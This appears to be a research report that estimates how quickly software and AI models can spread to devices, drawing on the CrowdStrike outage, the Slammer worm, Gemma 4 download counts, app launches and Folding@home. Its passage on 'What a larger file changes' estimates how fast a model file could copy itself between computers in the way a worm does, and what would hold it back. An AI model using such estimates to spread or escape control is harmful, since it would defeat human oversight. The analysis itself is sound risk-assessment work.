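CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. Companies, hospitals and governments run it on their machines, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it new files that describe attackers' methods. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company released one of these files for Windows, and computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file reached only computers that had a recent version of Falcon and were online during those 78 minutes.

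The next day, Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices (Microsoft, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). It had to estimate because it receives crash reports only from customers who choose to send them (Microsoft, *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, 2024). The effects were large because many of Falcon's customers run essential services. Airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures and emergency phone lines went down (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024).

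On average, the file reached about 109,000 computers a minute. Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million computers is a total, so it doesn't show how long the file took to reach half of them, but that must have taken less than 78 minutes. The time of day probably kept the total down, because it was just after midnight in New York and early morning in western Europe, when many office computers are off.

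### Why every customer got the file at once

The underlying fault had been on customers' computers for almost five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a new file set it off:

1. In February, a new version of Falcon added a way to examine communication between programs. Its definition listed 21 items of information, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests, and the first four sets of instructions that used this feature, accepted anything as the 21st item, so Falcon never tried to read it.
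3. The file of 19 July specified what the 21st item should be. Falcon looked for it, read past the end of its list and crashed.
4. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the crash brought down the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had a program that checked such files before release, but it also assumed that there were 21 items, and it passed the file.

New versions of Falcon itself already went out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the 19 July file, because CrowdStrike treated such files as settings, not code, and wanted them to arrive quickly enough to counter new attacks. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional hearing that the company released 10 to 12 of these files a day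 and sent each one "to all customers in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, which *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) calls "increasing rings of deployment". After each stage, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on how the computers are behaving. Customers can choose to receive the files early, at the general release or later, or they can refuse them. Meyers told the hearing that CrowdStrike cannot override that choice, even for an urgent threat. Customers who wait have less protection against new attacks in the meantime.

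If CrowdStrike had staged the July update, with 1 percent of the affected computers in the first ring, and had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had begun releasing its updates gradually after a similar failure in 2007.

### Days of repair

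Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. Many kept crashing at startup before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi and so left more time for the download. If that failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Meyers told the hearing that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

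CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and Meyers said most of the recovery came after that. The company's published figures compare the number of Windows computers connected to Falcon with the number before the update.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the file |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | Automated repairs begin |
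| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of computers are online |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online |

The last two times fell on the evenings of 24 and 29 July in California, which are the dates CrowdStrike gives. The number of connected computers normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so 99 percent is close to a full recovery. Reaching 97 percent took almost six days after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, more than 100 times as long as the file had been available. Reaching 99 percent took almost 11 days.

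The percentages make the repair look faster than it was because they include computers that never crashed. If half of the computers with Falcon had crashed, 97 percent online would mean that 6 percent of the crashed ones were still down.

Important services came back sooner than the average computer. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, using internet scans that were already running to detect ransomware attacks. About 58 percent of the hospital services timed in the study recovered within six hours, while 8 percent were down for more than 48 hours. The scans could detect only systems connected to the public internet, and hospitals may have repaired those before desktop computers.

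### Slammer's growth curve

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) from internet traffic, including packets sent to an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within 10 minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, an undercount because they could not observe every infected machine.

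The early growth fits the S-shaped curve for spread by infection. If Slammer had started on one computer out of 75,000 and kept up its initial pace, the formula gives:

- The growth rate is r = ln(2) ÷ 8.5 = 0.0815 per second.
- The time to half is ln(74,999) ÷ 0.0815 = 138 seconds.
- Growing from 50 to 90 percent takes another ln(9) ÷ 0.0815 = 27 seconds, so the worm reaches 90 percent after 165 seconds.

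The real worm fell behind this curve because its copies competed with each other for bandwidth. Growth slowed after about three minutes, when large parts of the network could carry no more traffic. The worm therefore reached half of the vulnerable computers between about two and ten minutes after it started. In the worked example at the start of this report, the S-shaped curve took 14.8 days.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and separate from normal use. This relieved the networks but didn't limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that only automatic defences could work at this speed. It also noted that the heavy traffic had revealed the worm. If the traffic had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably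 have taken hours or days.

### What a larger file changes

Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single 404-byte network packet. A 4 GB model is about ten million times larger. The table shows how long one copy of each takes to cross a 50 Mbit/s connection. The 40 KB figure for CrowdStrike's file comes from Elbuz's *How a 40KB CrowdStrike File Caused Chaos on 8.5 Million Computers*, which is not a strong source, but the comparison would hold even if the file had been ten times larger.

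| File | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.00006 seconds |
| CrowdStrike's file | 40 KB | 0.006 seconds |
| Small AI model | 4 GB | 640 seconds |

File size also affects how much bandwidth a vendor's servers need. Sending 40 KB to 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes requires an average of about 0.6 gigabits per second, which a single well-connected server can supply. Sending 4 GB to the same computers in the same time would require 58 terabits per second, 100,000 times as much.

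Slammer's small size only partly explains its speed. The Code Red worm of 2001 was about 4 KB, ten times the size of Slammer, but its doubling time was 37 minutes, about 260 times as long as Slammer's. Moore and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Code Red having to wait for a reply from another computer before it could send itself. Slammer fitted into one packet and needed no reply. A 4 GB file fills more than two million packets, and the receiving computer has to confirm that they have arrived.

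File size would prevent a model from spreading from computer to computer in minutes, but size alone would not prevent it from spreading widely within a day. Suppose every computer with a 4 GB model file sent it to one other computer at a time, at 50 Mbit/s. The number of copies could double every 640 seconds at best, so one copy could become more than 100 million after 27 doublings, or 4.8 hours. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download, and at 10 Mbit/s the same growth would take 24 hours. Both times assume that every transfer succeeds and that a suitable computer is always available to receive the next copy.

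One obstacle is the amount of traffic. At its peak, Slammer sent about 55 million packets a second, or 178 gigabits per second, enough to cut off many sites. The same traffic would carry fewer than six copies of a 4 GB model per second. Sending 100 million copies in a day would take about 37 terabits per second, roughly 200 times Slammer's peak. Networks have grown enormously since 2003, but their operators would still notice millions of home computers starting to send out gigabytes of data.

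A computer's owner might not notice a model being installed. Chrome's 4 GB model sat on Alexander Hanff's Mac for five days before he noticed it. Large downloads look normal to the owner and the network when they come from a company that already sends them, so a model's size is a better safeguard against self-spreading code than against a vendor.

The other obstacle is that few machines share the flaw a worm needs. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers and Code Red more than 359,000, which is still less than half of one percent of 100 million. A more common flaw would let a worm infect more machines, and Moore and colleagues warned that Slammer would have done far more harm if it had attacked more widespread software. But many devices with the flaw could not run the model. Phones and computers from different makers run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to cover most of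 the 800 million eligible devices.

CrowdStrike's file avoided this obstacle because customers had already installed Falcon and allowed it to receive updates. It still reached only 8.5 million computers. To reach hundreds of millions of devices within hours, the sender would need an installed base as large as that of Chrome, Windows or a major phone maker.

### Switching on a model that is already there

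Delivering a model means moving gigabytes to each device, but activating one may take only a short instruction. The CrowdStrike incident shows that delivery and activation can happen months apart. Falcon's new feature reached computers through a staged release that began in February, and in July a small file changed what the feature did. Falcon's AI models for detecting attacks arrive with new versions of the program, not with the small files.

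A vendor that had delivered a language model weeks ahead could turn it on everywhere within an hour through a system like Chrome's variations server. Sending a 40 KB activation instruction to 100 million devices would take 4 terabytes of data, while sending them the 4 GB model itself would take 400 petabytes, 100,000 times as much.

The speed of activation then depends mainly on how often devices check for instructions. If each device checks once every T hours, and the checks are spread evenly over that interval, the share of online devices that has the instruction after t hours is t ÷ T. With hourly checks, half of them have it after 30 minutes and all of them after an hour. With checks every five hours, as in Chrome in 2009, half have it after two and a half hours. Computers that are switched off get it later, but most phones stay on all day. Loading the model adds little time, since a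 device that reads 1 GB per second from storage needs four seconds for a 4 GB file.

If the first sign of trouble appears only when people start using a model, and 100 million devices already hold it by then, the response window for that many devices has closed. Delivering the model in stages doesn't necessarily help. Falcon's faulty code passed through every stage of its release without causing a crash, because nothing on those computers had yet used the 21st item. A model could likewise sit on devices for months without anyone seeing how it behaves in use, unless the vendor also activates it in stages.

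A vendor can switch a model off as fast as it switched it on, provided that the device still works and the vendor still controls the software. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers, so repairs took days even though the update was out for only 78 minutes. A faulty language model would probably leave the device running and able to receive a new instruction. But the crashes alerted CrowdStrike almost at once, whereas a model that gives dangerous help to a few users might run for weeks before anyone reported it.

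## Downloads that people choose: Gemma 4 and record app launches

CrowdStrike could reach 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes because its customers had already installed Falcon. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such channel. It can put the weights on a website, but they spread only when somebody downloads them. Google's Gemma 4 spread this way in 2026. It probably reached far fewer devices than the 100 million in two months that its download count suggests, because software, rather than people, makes many of the downloads.

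### Google's count

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 in several sizes, two of them meant for phones. *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4* (Eisinger, 2026), a post on Google's blog, reported that downloads had passed 150 million by 9 June, 68 days after the release. That is an average of 2.2 million a day. At the same pace, Gemma 4 would have passed 200 million downloads around the start of July.

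Google launched the first Gemma in February 2024, and the whole family took almost 15 months to reach 150 million downloads, according to *Google's Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads* (Wiggers, 2025). Gemma 4 was therefore downloaded more than six times as fast. But *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that their combined downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. Much of Gemma 4's advantage may reflect this growth in downloads of open models generally.

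Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), published the day the model came out, put total downloads of the Gemma family at over 400 million. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced a billion on 20 August, a gain of about 600 million in 20 weeks. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, counted only 418 million downloads for Google from the start of 2026 to mid-August, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Google must therefore be including downloads from other websites or counting differently.

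Google has not published how it counted Gemma's billion downloads or which platforms it included, according to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*. Gus Martins, a Google engineer, said the figure excludes Android and Chrome. That is a large omission, since the two phone-sized Gemma 4 models are also the basis of the next Gemini Nano for Android (TNW, 2026). The omission is helpful for this section because it keeps models that users did not request out of the count.

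### What a download counter records

A model may consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for one of them, usually a short settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, including a HEAD request, which retrieves only details such as the file's size and date. A program that checks for updates whenever it starts can therefore add a download each time without fetching any weights.

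Automated systems make many of these requests. Programmers test their software on a fresh virtual machine after each change, and the machine downloads the model again for every test. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models, download a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that helps search engines compare sentences. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), while Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). People can download most models without an account, but that alone can't explain the gap between downloads and users.

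Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's internal records, which remove some repeat downloads. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* states that each user counts at most once per model per day. On that basis, people and programs made about 2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 (the abstract gives 2.2 billion and the introduction 1.7 billion). The public counters showed 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). The public total was 20 to 27 times as large.

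That ratio probably exaggerates the repetition for Gemma 4. More than 90 percent of the downloads in the public count of leading publishers were for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which automated systems favour because they load quickly. But the corrected count still includes repeats. A program that fetches a model every day for a month counts 30 times, and a person who tries three sizes of Gemma 4 on one laptop counts three times.

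Other habits make the counts too low. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and copy it to all its own machines. Many people also prefer a version that a volunteer has compressed and converted to a format that suits home computers, and those downloads are counted under the volunteer's account. Of 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, Alibaba published only 54, according to The AI Wire. Programs such as Ollama, which downloads and runs models on a personal computer, have their own libraries and download counts.

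Download counts for the same models can differ by a third. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 2.05 billion in the first seven and a half months of 2026.

### From 200 million downloads to a number of devices

The table estimates how many phones and personal computers hold a copy of Gemma 4, based on 200 million downloads. All the percentages and ratios are assumptions. The 5 percent in the low estimate comes from the ratio of about 20 to 1 for Hugging Face as a whole. The high estimate is based on the assumption that a new language model attracts far less automatic traffic than the old, tiny models that dominate Hugging Face's download total.

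| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads counted | 200 million | 200 million |
| After removing repeats by the same user on the same day | 10 million (5%) | 50 million (25%) |
| After allowing for several sizes and later days | 5 million (2 per device) | 40 million (1.25 per device) |
| On phones and personal computers, not servers | 2 million (40%) | 32 million (80%) |
| After adding copies that Google did not count | 2 million (none) | 40 million (a quarter more) |

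So 200 million downloads correspond to between 2 and 40 million devices. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows what the download count includes. According to TNW, nearly 9 million developers were using Ollama in July 2026. This independent figure falls within the range, but not all of those developers use Gemma, and many Gemma users have never installed Ollama.

Forty million devices after about three months would be 5 percent of the 800 million eligible devices in the worked example at the start of this report. On these assumptions, Gemma 4 fell well short of 100 million devices.

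### Why growth slows early

Lambert and Brand also recorded how downloads of individual models grew after release. Qwen3.5-4B, which is about the right size for a phone, had an unusually strong launch in early 2026. After 60 days it had four times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. The last column gives the growth rate r from the S-shaped curve, calculated between each pair of dates.

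| Days after release | Downloads on Hugging Face | Growth rate r, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 | – |
| 14 | 751,000 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 0.07 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 0.03 |

If growth had continued at the second week's rate, the model would have passed 100 million downloads on about day 37. Instead it had 6.3 million on day 60. The S-shaped curve predicts a slowdown only as the model nears its ceiling, but these downloads would have covered less than 1 percent of eligible devices even if each had gone to a different one. Growth slowed because fewer people were left who wanted the model, while nearly all suitable devices were still without it. When people choose whether to download a model, the ceiling in the formula depends on demand, and a forecast based on the first two weeks will be far too high.

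Daily downloads, however, were still rising after a month, from about 24,000 in the first week to 130,000 in the second month. News coverage usually peaks within days of a release, so one likely explanation is that developers were building the model into software that downloaded it automatically.

Early figures for Gemma 4 are harder to interpret. PulseAugur's *Google's Gemma 4 model surpasses 2 million downloads, driving on-device AI adoption*, a machine-written summary, reported just over 2 million downloads after a week. A few weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a figure of 50 million, according to PulseAugur's *Google's Gemma 4 model sees 50M downloads and 1500 community models*. The two figures probably count different things, though a 25-fold increase in that time is possible.

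### Threads, DeepSeek and iOS 7

Popular apps show how quickly people can adopt software that is easy to download. Meta launched Threads, a social network similar to Twitter, on 5 July 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reported 10 million sign-ups after seven hours and 100 million within five days, even though Threads was not yet available in the European Union.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chat app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that the app had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, almost twice as many as ChatGPT's app had in its first 18 days.

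| Launch | What was counted | Count | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 7, September 2013 | Downloads of a system update | 200 million | 5 | 40 million |
| Threads, July 2023 | New accounts | 100 million | 5 | 20 million |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | Downloads, including repeats | 150 million | 68 | 2.2 million |
| DeepSeek app, January 2025 | App downloads | 16 million | 18 | 0.9 million |

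Threads had advantages that few developers could match. Anyone with an Instagram account could join with a few taps and bring along their username and the list of people they followed, and Instagram had more than a billion users. A few days earlier, Twitter had also limited how many posts people could read, so many of its users were looking for an alternative. DeepSeek had no such base of accounts, but its rise coincided with a one-day fall of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's market value, and the story was on front pages around the world. Both apps were free, far smaller than 4 GB, and able to run on almost any recent phone.

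These apps ran on almost any phone because the models ran on the companies' servers. Installing one gave the user an interface but not the model's weights. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so downloads of its app and its model can be compared. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone or an ordinary PC. According to Lambert and Brand, Hugging Face had counted 24.8 million downloads of R1 by May 2026, 16 months after its release, though repeat downloads inflate this count as they do others. DeepSeek's app reached two-thirds of that number in 18 days.

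A hardware requirement would have sharply reduced the number of people who could join in both launches. By the earlier estimate, about 800 million of 4.8 billion devices, or one in six, could run a 4 GB model. If Threads had required such a device and its users' phones were typical, only about 17 million of its first 100 million users could have joined. The actual loss would be smaller, because people who try new apps in the first week tend to own newer phones.

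A large file size alone does not prevent a download from spreading quickly. People also had to choose to download iOS 7, which was large for 2013, yet it spread twice as fast as Threads. Every iPhone owner could find the update in Settings, knew that it would work on their phone, and could start it with a tap. An independent developer can offer a file of the same size but can't distribute it through Settings.

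Use may also fall after a fast launch. Zuckerberg told his staff that more than half of the people who had joined Threads had stopped using it by the end of July 2023. Losing users is a commercial problem for a social network, but it matters less to a model's reach, because the file stays on the device until somebody deletes it and the developer cannot recall it.

### OpenClaw and the trouble with popularity scores

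OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, and can read files and operate other programs. An accurate count of its installations would show how many people are willing to set up such software themselves.

Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Wins* (2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenClaw had passed 210,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People can star a project to bookmark it without installing it, or install it without starring it, so the count is a poor measure of how many computers have the program. A computer with OpenClaw installed also may not hold a copy of any model's weights, because the program can send its work to a model in a data centre.

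Neither stars nor Hugging Face likes show how many devices run a model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Yet only one model is among both the site's 25 most liked and its 25 most downloaded, and no model from 2026 had reached the most-downloaded list by August. Likes come in the weeks after a model's release, while downloads accumulate over years as software comes to depend on it.

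### How packaging changes who gets the model

Someone who wants to run a bare model file has to choose among several sizes and levels of compression, find a program that can load it, and work out whether it will fit in memory. Opera's manual updates spread slowly because they also required work from users, and those users had already installed the browser once, whereas most phone owners have never loaded a model.

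Programs such as LM Studio remove most of these steps. LM Studio shows users a list of models and downloads the one they choose, already compressed. After removing same-day repeats, Longpre and colleagues found that LM Studio's community account received 16.4 percent of the downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6 percent for Qwen's. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) explain in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that counting downloads this way suits LM Studio because its users have to download a model only once. It is also closer to a count of people than the public counters are. Much of the real demand for open models evidently goes to whoever makes them easiest to run.

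The simplest packaging on a phone is an app. Google's AI Edge Gallery, for iPhones and Android phones, lets people try Gemma 4 without handling the file themselves. It appeals mainly to people who are curious about AI models. BetterSpeak, an English-tutoring app from HubX, also puts model weights on the phones of people who just want English lessons. According to Eisinger, it runs a 4-bit version of the smallest Gemma 4 model on the phone, so that learners can practise speaking without an internet connection.

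Packaging can also solve the problem of incompatible chips. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google released a version of the smallest Gemma 4 model for the AI chip in its Pixel phones. App developers can use this version without preparing the model for that chip themselves.

A model could reach the most phones through apps that people already have. India's National Health Authority has built Gemma 4 into Aarogya Setu 2.0, a health app with over 100 million Android downloads, to convert medical reports into a standard format. Google has not said whether the app runs the model on phones or how many phones hold it. But if an app of that size included the weights in an update, one developer could put the model on 100 million phones without each owner deciding to download it.

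### What a large jump in capability would do to demand

People who already run open models would switch quickly. Lambert and Brand observe that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users tend to pick the best open model available. Switching requires one download and no new software. If this group is about as large as the 2 to 40 million devices estimated for Gemma 4, a much better model could reach most of it within weeks, but that would still be well short of 100 million devices.

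Everyone else with an internet connection can already use a free chat app, and the model behind it is better than anything that fits on a phone. A small model that only matched it would save subscription fees, keep conversations private and work offline. Some people care a great deal about these benefits, but most chat users have not installed a local model to get them. A jump in quality would remove the main drawback of local models without giving satisfied users of cloud models a strong reason to switch.

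Demand would be much stronger if the small model could do something people couldn't get elsewhere. It might answer requests that AI companies refuse, or work overnight on a task that would be expensive in the cloud. Press coverage would follow, as it did for DeepSeek, and reach people who have never heard of open weights. Some of them would find that their phones couldn't run the model, and others would give up during the download.

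To estimate roughly how much interest this route would need, suppose that 70 percent of interested people with a suitable device complete the installation.

- If one interested person in six has a suitable device, 100 million copies require 100 ÷ (1/6 × 0.7) = 857 million interested people.
- If half of them do, because early adopters own better devices, the number is 100 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7) = 286 million.

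Threads, the fastest app launch in the table, attracted 100 million people in five days with Instagram's support. An independent developer would need to attract about three to nine times as many people without that support. This could happen over several months, but it is very unlikely within a week.

App developers could shorten that time considerably, because they have a stronger motive than most owners. They don't have to pay a data centre to process requests that a phone handles itself. Google publishes Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies build it into commercial products without asking permission or paying. If a far more capable model came with similar terms, a few apps with hundreds of millions of users could adopt it to cut costs, and their users might never learn they had it. The speed would then depend on how long those companies took to test the model, and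 on whether Apple and Google allowed such large downloads through their app stores.

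## Folding@home in 2020: idle computers put to work

Volunteers for Folding@home, a research project that simulates proteins, install a program that does work for someone else and adds to their electricity bill. That is a bigger request than asking people to download a model or an app they want to use. When the project turned to the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 devices to roughly a million within three months. This is the clearest measured case of people putting idle private hardware to joint use, but only about one in a thousand of the computers that could have joined did.

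### Work that divides into independent pieces

In volunteer computing, a central server sends small pieces of a calculation to people's computers, which work on them using spare processing power. Folding@home calls these pieces work units. According to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021), a unit takes tens of minutes to a few days, and the computer contacts the server only at the beginning and the end, so a slow connection does little harm. If someone switches a computer off for good, the project loses the work done on one unit and can send that unit to somebody else.

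Many calculations can't be divided among separate computers. Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University wanted to simulate how a protein folds into its working shape, but simulating even a small protein could take a single computer thousands of years. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, recall that the group took inspiration from Napster, a service that let people share music directly from their computers. The group found a way to split the job and opened the project to the public in 2000.

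The method works because a simple protein can fold at any moment. It stays unfolded until random movement carries it over a single barrier. If folding takes 1,000 microseconds on average and 10,000 computers each simulate 1 microsecond, each simulation has about a 0.1 percent chance of including a folding event, so about ten will include one. Researchers can calculate the folding rate from that number.

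If the protein has to cross two such barriers in sequence, though, a one-microsecond simulation has about a 1 in 2 million chance of including both crossings, so all 10,000 simulations would probably end too early. A single simulation of 10,000 microseconds, the same total time, would almost certainly include both. The project later developed statistical models that combine many short simulations into a map of the whole process, but that took years of research specific to proteins.

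### From 30,000 devices to about a million

Folding@home began simulating the COVID-19 virus's proteins in February 2020 and asked for volunteers. More than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to the project's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. Gregory Bowman, the project's director, told the US National Science Foundation that he noticed the strain on its servers at about that time and thought it was a bug (Wondwossen, *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*).

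Growth from 30,000 to 430,000 devices in 14 days gives an early growth rate for the S-shaped curve:

r = ln(430,000 ÷ 30,000) ÷ 14 = 0.19 per day

The number of devices was doubling every 3.6 days. At that pace it would have passed 100 million on day 43, but growth soon slowed. Zimmerman and colleagues report that Folding@home passed a million devices in less than three months, while Voelz and colleagues say it took about a month.

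Some counts are much higher. Wondwossen reports 4.5 million volunteers after less than three months, and Strait (2020), in *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer*, reports more than 4 million computers in June. These figures probably include people who had already left. The figure of one million may include them too, because its accompanying chart shows cumulative users.

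The hardware count is a useful check on the figure of "about a million" devices, since it covers only those that took part within a three-day window. It peaked at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. In March, the project's statistics page listed 386,529 processors with 2,970,711 cores, or 7.7 cores per processor, according to figures a volunteer copied into the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*. At the same ratio, 4.8 million cores would belong to about 620,000 computers. Many of the GPUs were probably in those same computers, but counting each as a separate device brings the total to 900,000. "About a million" is therefore a fair figure for the peak, though perhaps a little high.

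### How the project measured an exaFLOP

According to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*, on 25 March 2020 the project became the world's first computing system to pass one exaFLOPS, a billion billion operations per second, and ran at about 1.5 exaFLOPS that day. Zimmerman and colleagues put the peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS because they counted devices over three days, while the project's website used a longer period. A user in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* understood that period to be 50 days, which would include many computers that had stopped contributing.

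Nobody measured the speed of each machine. The researchers counted the devices and assumed a speed for each type:

- 280,000 GPUs × 3.53 trillion operations per second = 0.99 exaFLOPS
- 4.8 million processor cores × 0.0127 trillion = 0.06 exaFLOPS

The sum is 1.05, close to the published 1.01. GPUs supplied about 94 percent of it, so gaming PCs did nearly all the computing.

The assumed GPU speed is "x86-equivalent", meaning it counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work. A GPU can do some complicated operations, such as a square root, in fewer steps. Counting the GPUs' own operations instead, at 1.672 trillion per second each, gives a total of 0.53 exaFLOPS. But a good gaming card from 2014 was three times as fast as the researchers assumed. The true speed could easily have been half or twice the published figure, and either would have beaten Summit, the fastest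 supercomputer of the time, at 0.2 exaFLOPS. However, the volunteers' computers could not work together on one problem as Summit's processors could.

### Too many volunteers for the servers

By 12 March, volunteers in the forum thread *out of work?????* were complaining that their computers had received no work for 24 or even 48 hours. A site administrator, quoted in the thread *COVID-19* (2020), explained that computers were requesting work at more than ten times the rate of a week earlier, and the servers couldn't meet the demand. Researchers also had to prepare new simulations before there was more work to send.

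Adding servers didn't solve the problem at first. At the end of March, Hackaday's *Behind the scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) quoted a forum moderator who said that each time the project doubled its server capacity, the number of people trying to help quadrupled. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and other companies then helped the project expand, and a government grant paid for more servers.

A similar project for language models would need far less server capacity per device, because text takes up little data. Suppose a million devices each write 5,000 tokens, or about 20 KB, every five and a half minutes. Together they would return about 0.5 gigabits per second, which one well-connected server could receive. Finding a million useful questions every few minutes and checking the answers would be much harder than receiving the data.

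### The decline

Most of the new volunteers left. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a forum thread from March 2025, one volunteer reported that the number of active users had mostly stayed between 8,000 and 12,000 since the pandemic surge ended. In August 2025 a site moderator put it at around 6,500, replying to vica153 (2025) in *How many people are really contributing to F@H?*. These figures count anyone who completes one work unit a week. Some people run several machines, so the number of devices is higher, but it is probably lower than the 30,000 the project had before the pandemic. By the end of October 2025 the project's speed was about 25 petaFLOPS, less than 3 percent of the peak.

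One team's figures show the same fall without mixing people and devices. Team AnandTech, a group from a computer hardware forum, had 1,481 active users on its best day, 19 April 2020, according to StefanR5R in *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*. In early January 2026, StefanR5R counted about 45 a day, 97 percent fewer, even though the team was trying to set a record that month.

One forum member wrote that everyone was enthusiastic for the first month and left when the electricity bills arrived. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is plausible because the program keeps a gaming card under constant load, which uses far more power than leaving it idle. The work is also concentrated among a few people, and vica153 guessed that about 350 users did most of it.

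### What share of owners take part

Folding@home withdrew its Android app in February 2018, so in 2020 people could join with a computer but not a phone. The world had roughly 1.5 billion personal computers. A million devices would be 0.1 percent of the suitable computers if 1 billion were suitable, and 0.2 percent if 500 million were. Even the count of 4.5 million, which probably includes people who had left, would be 0.9 percent of 500 million.

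These shares of the 800 million devices that could run a 4 GB model come to between 800,000 and 7 million volunteers. The lower figure seems more likely for most causes, because few will have the advantage Folding@home had in March 2020. People all over the world were stuck at home and frightened of a disease, and the project offered them a way to help fight it. But the shortage of work units may have reduced the number of Folding@home volunteers, because some people whose computers sat idle for two days presumably gave up.

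A million volunteers would add little to the world's AI computing power. If each ran a 4 GB model at the phone limit of 15 tokens per second, together they would generate 15 million tokens per second. About 360 H100s could do the same, based on the earlier estimate for H100s that each serve 50 users. Volunteers with gaming cards would raise the total, as they did for Folding@home.

These shares apply only when each owner has to hear of a project, install its program and keep it running. They don't measure how many devices store a file. Chrome has probably put Gemini Nano on 100 million or more computers without asking their owners. A vendor that set its devices to compute together by default could start with most of its installed base, but it would lose some of those devices once owners noticed the heat and shorter battery life.

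### Separate copies of a model

Language models suit volunteer computing when each device has a complete copy and answers its own question. The device receives a short text, works offline and sends back another short text. Ordinary desktop computers can do this too, not only phones and gaming PCs. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that the ordinary processor of a 2022 desktop ran a 2-billion-parameter model at 19.4 tokens per second and a 27-billion-parameter one at 2.36, which is fast enough for overnight work.

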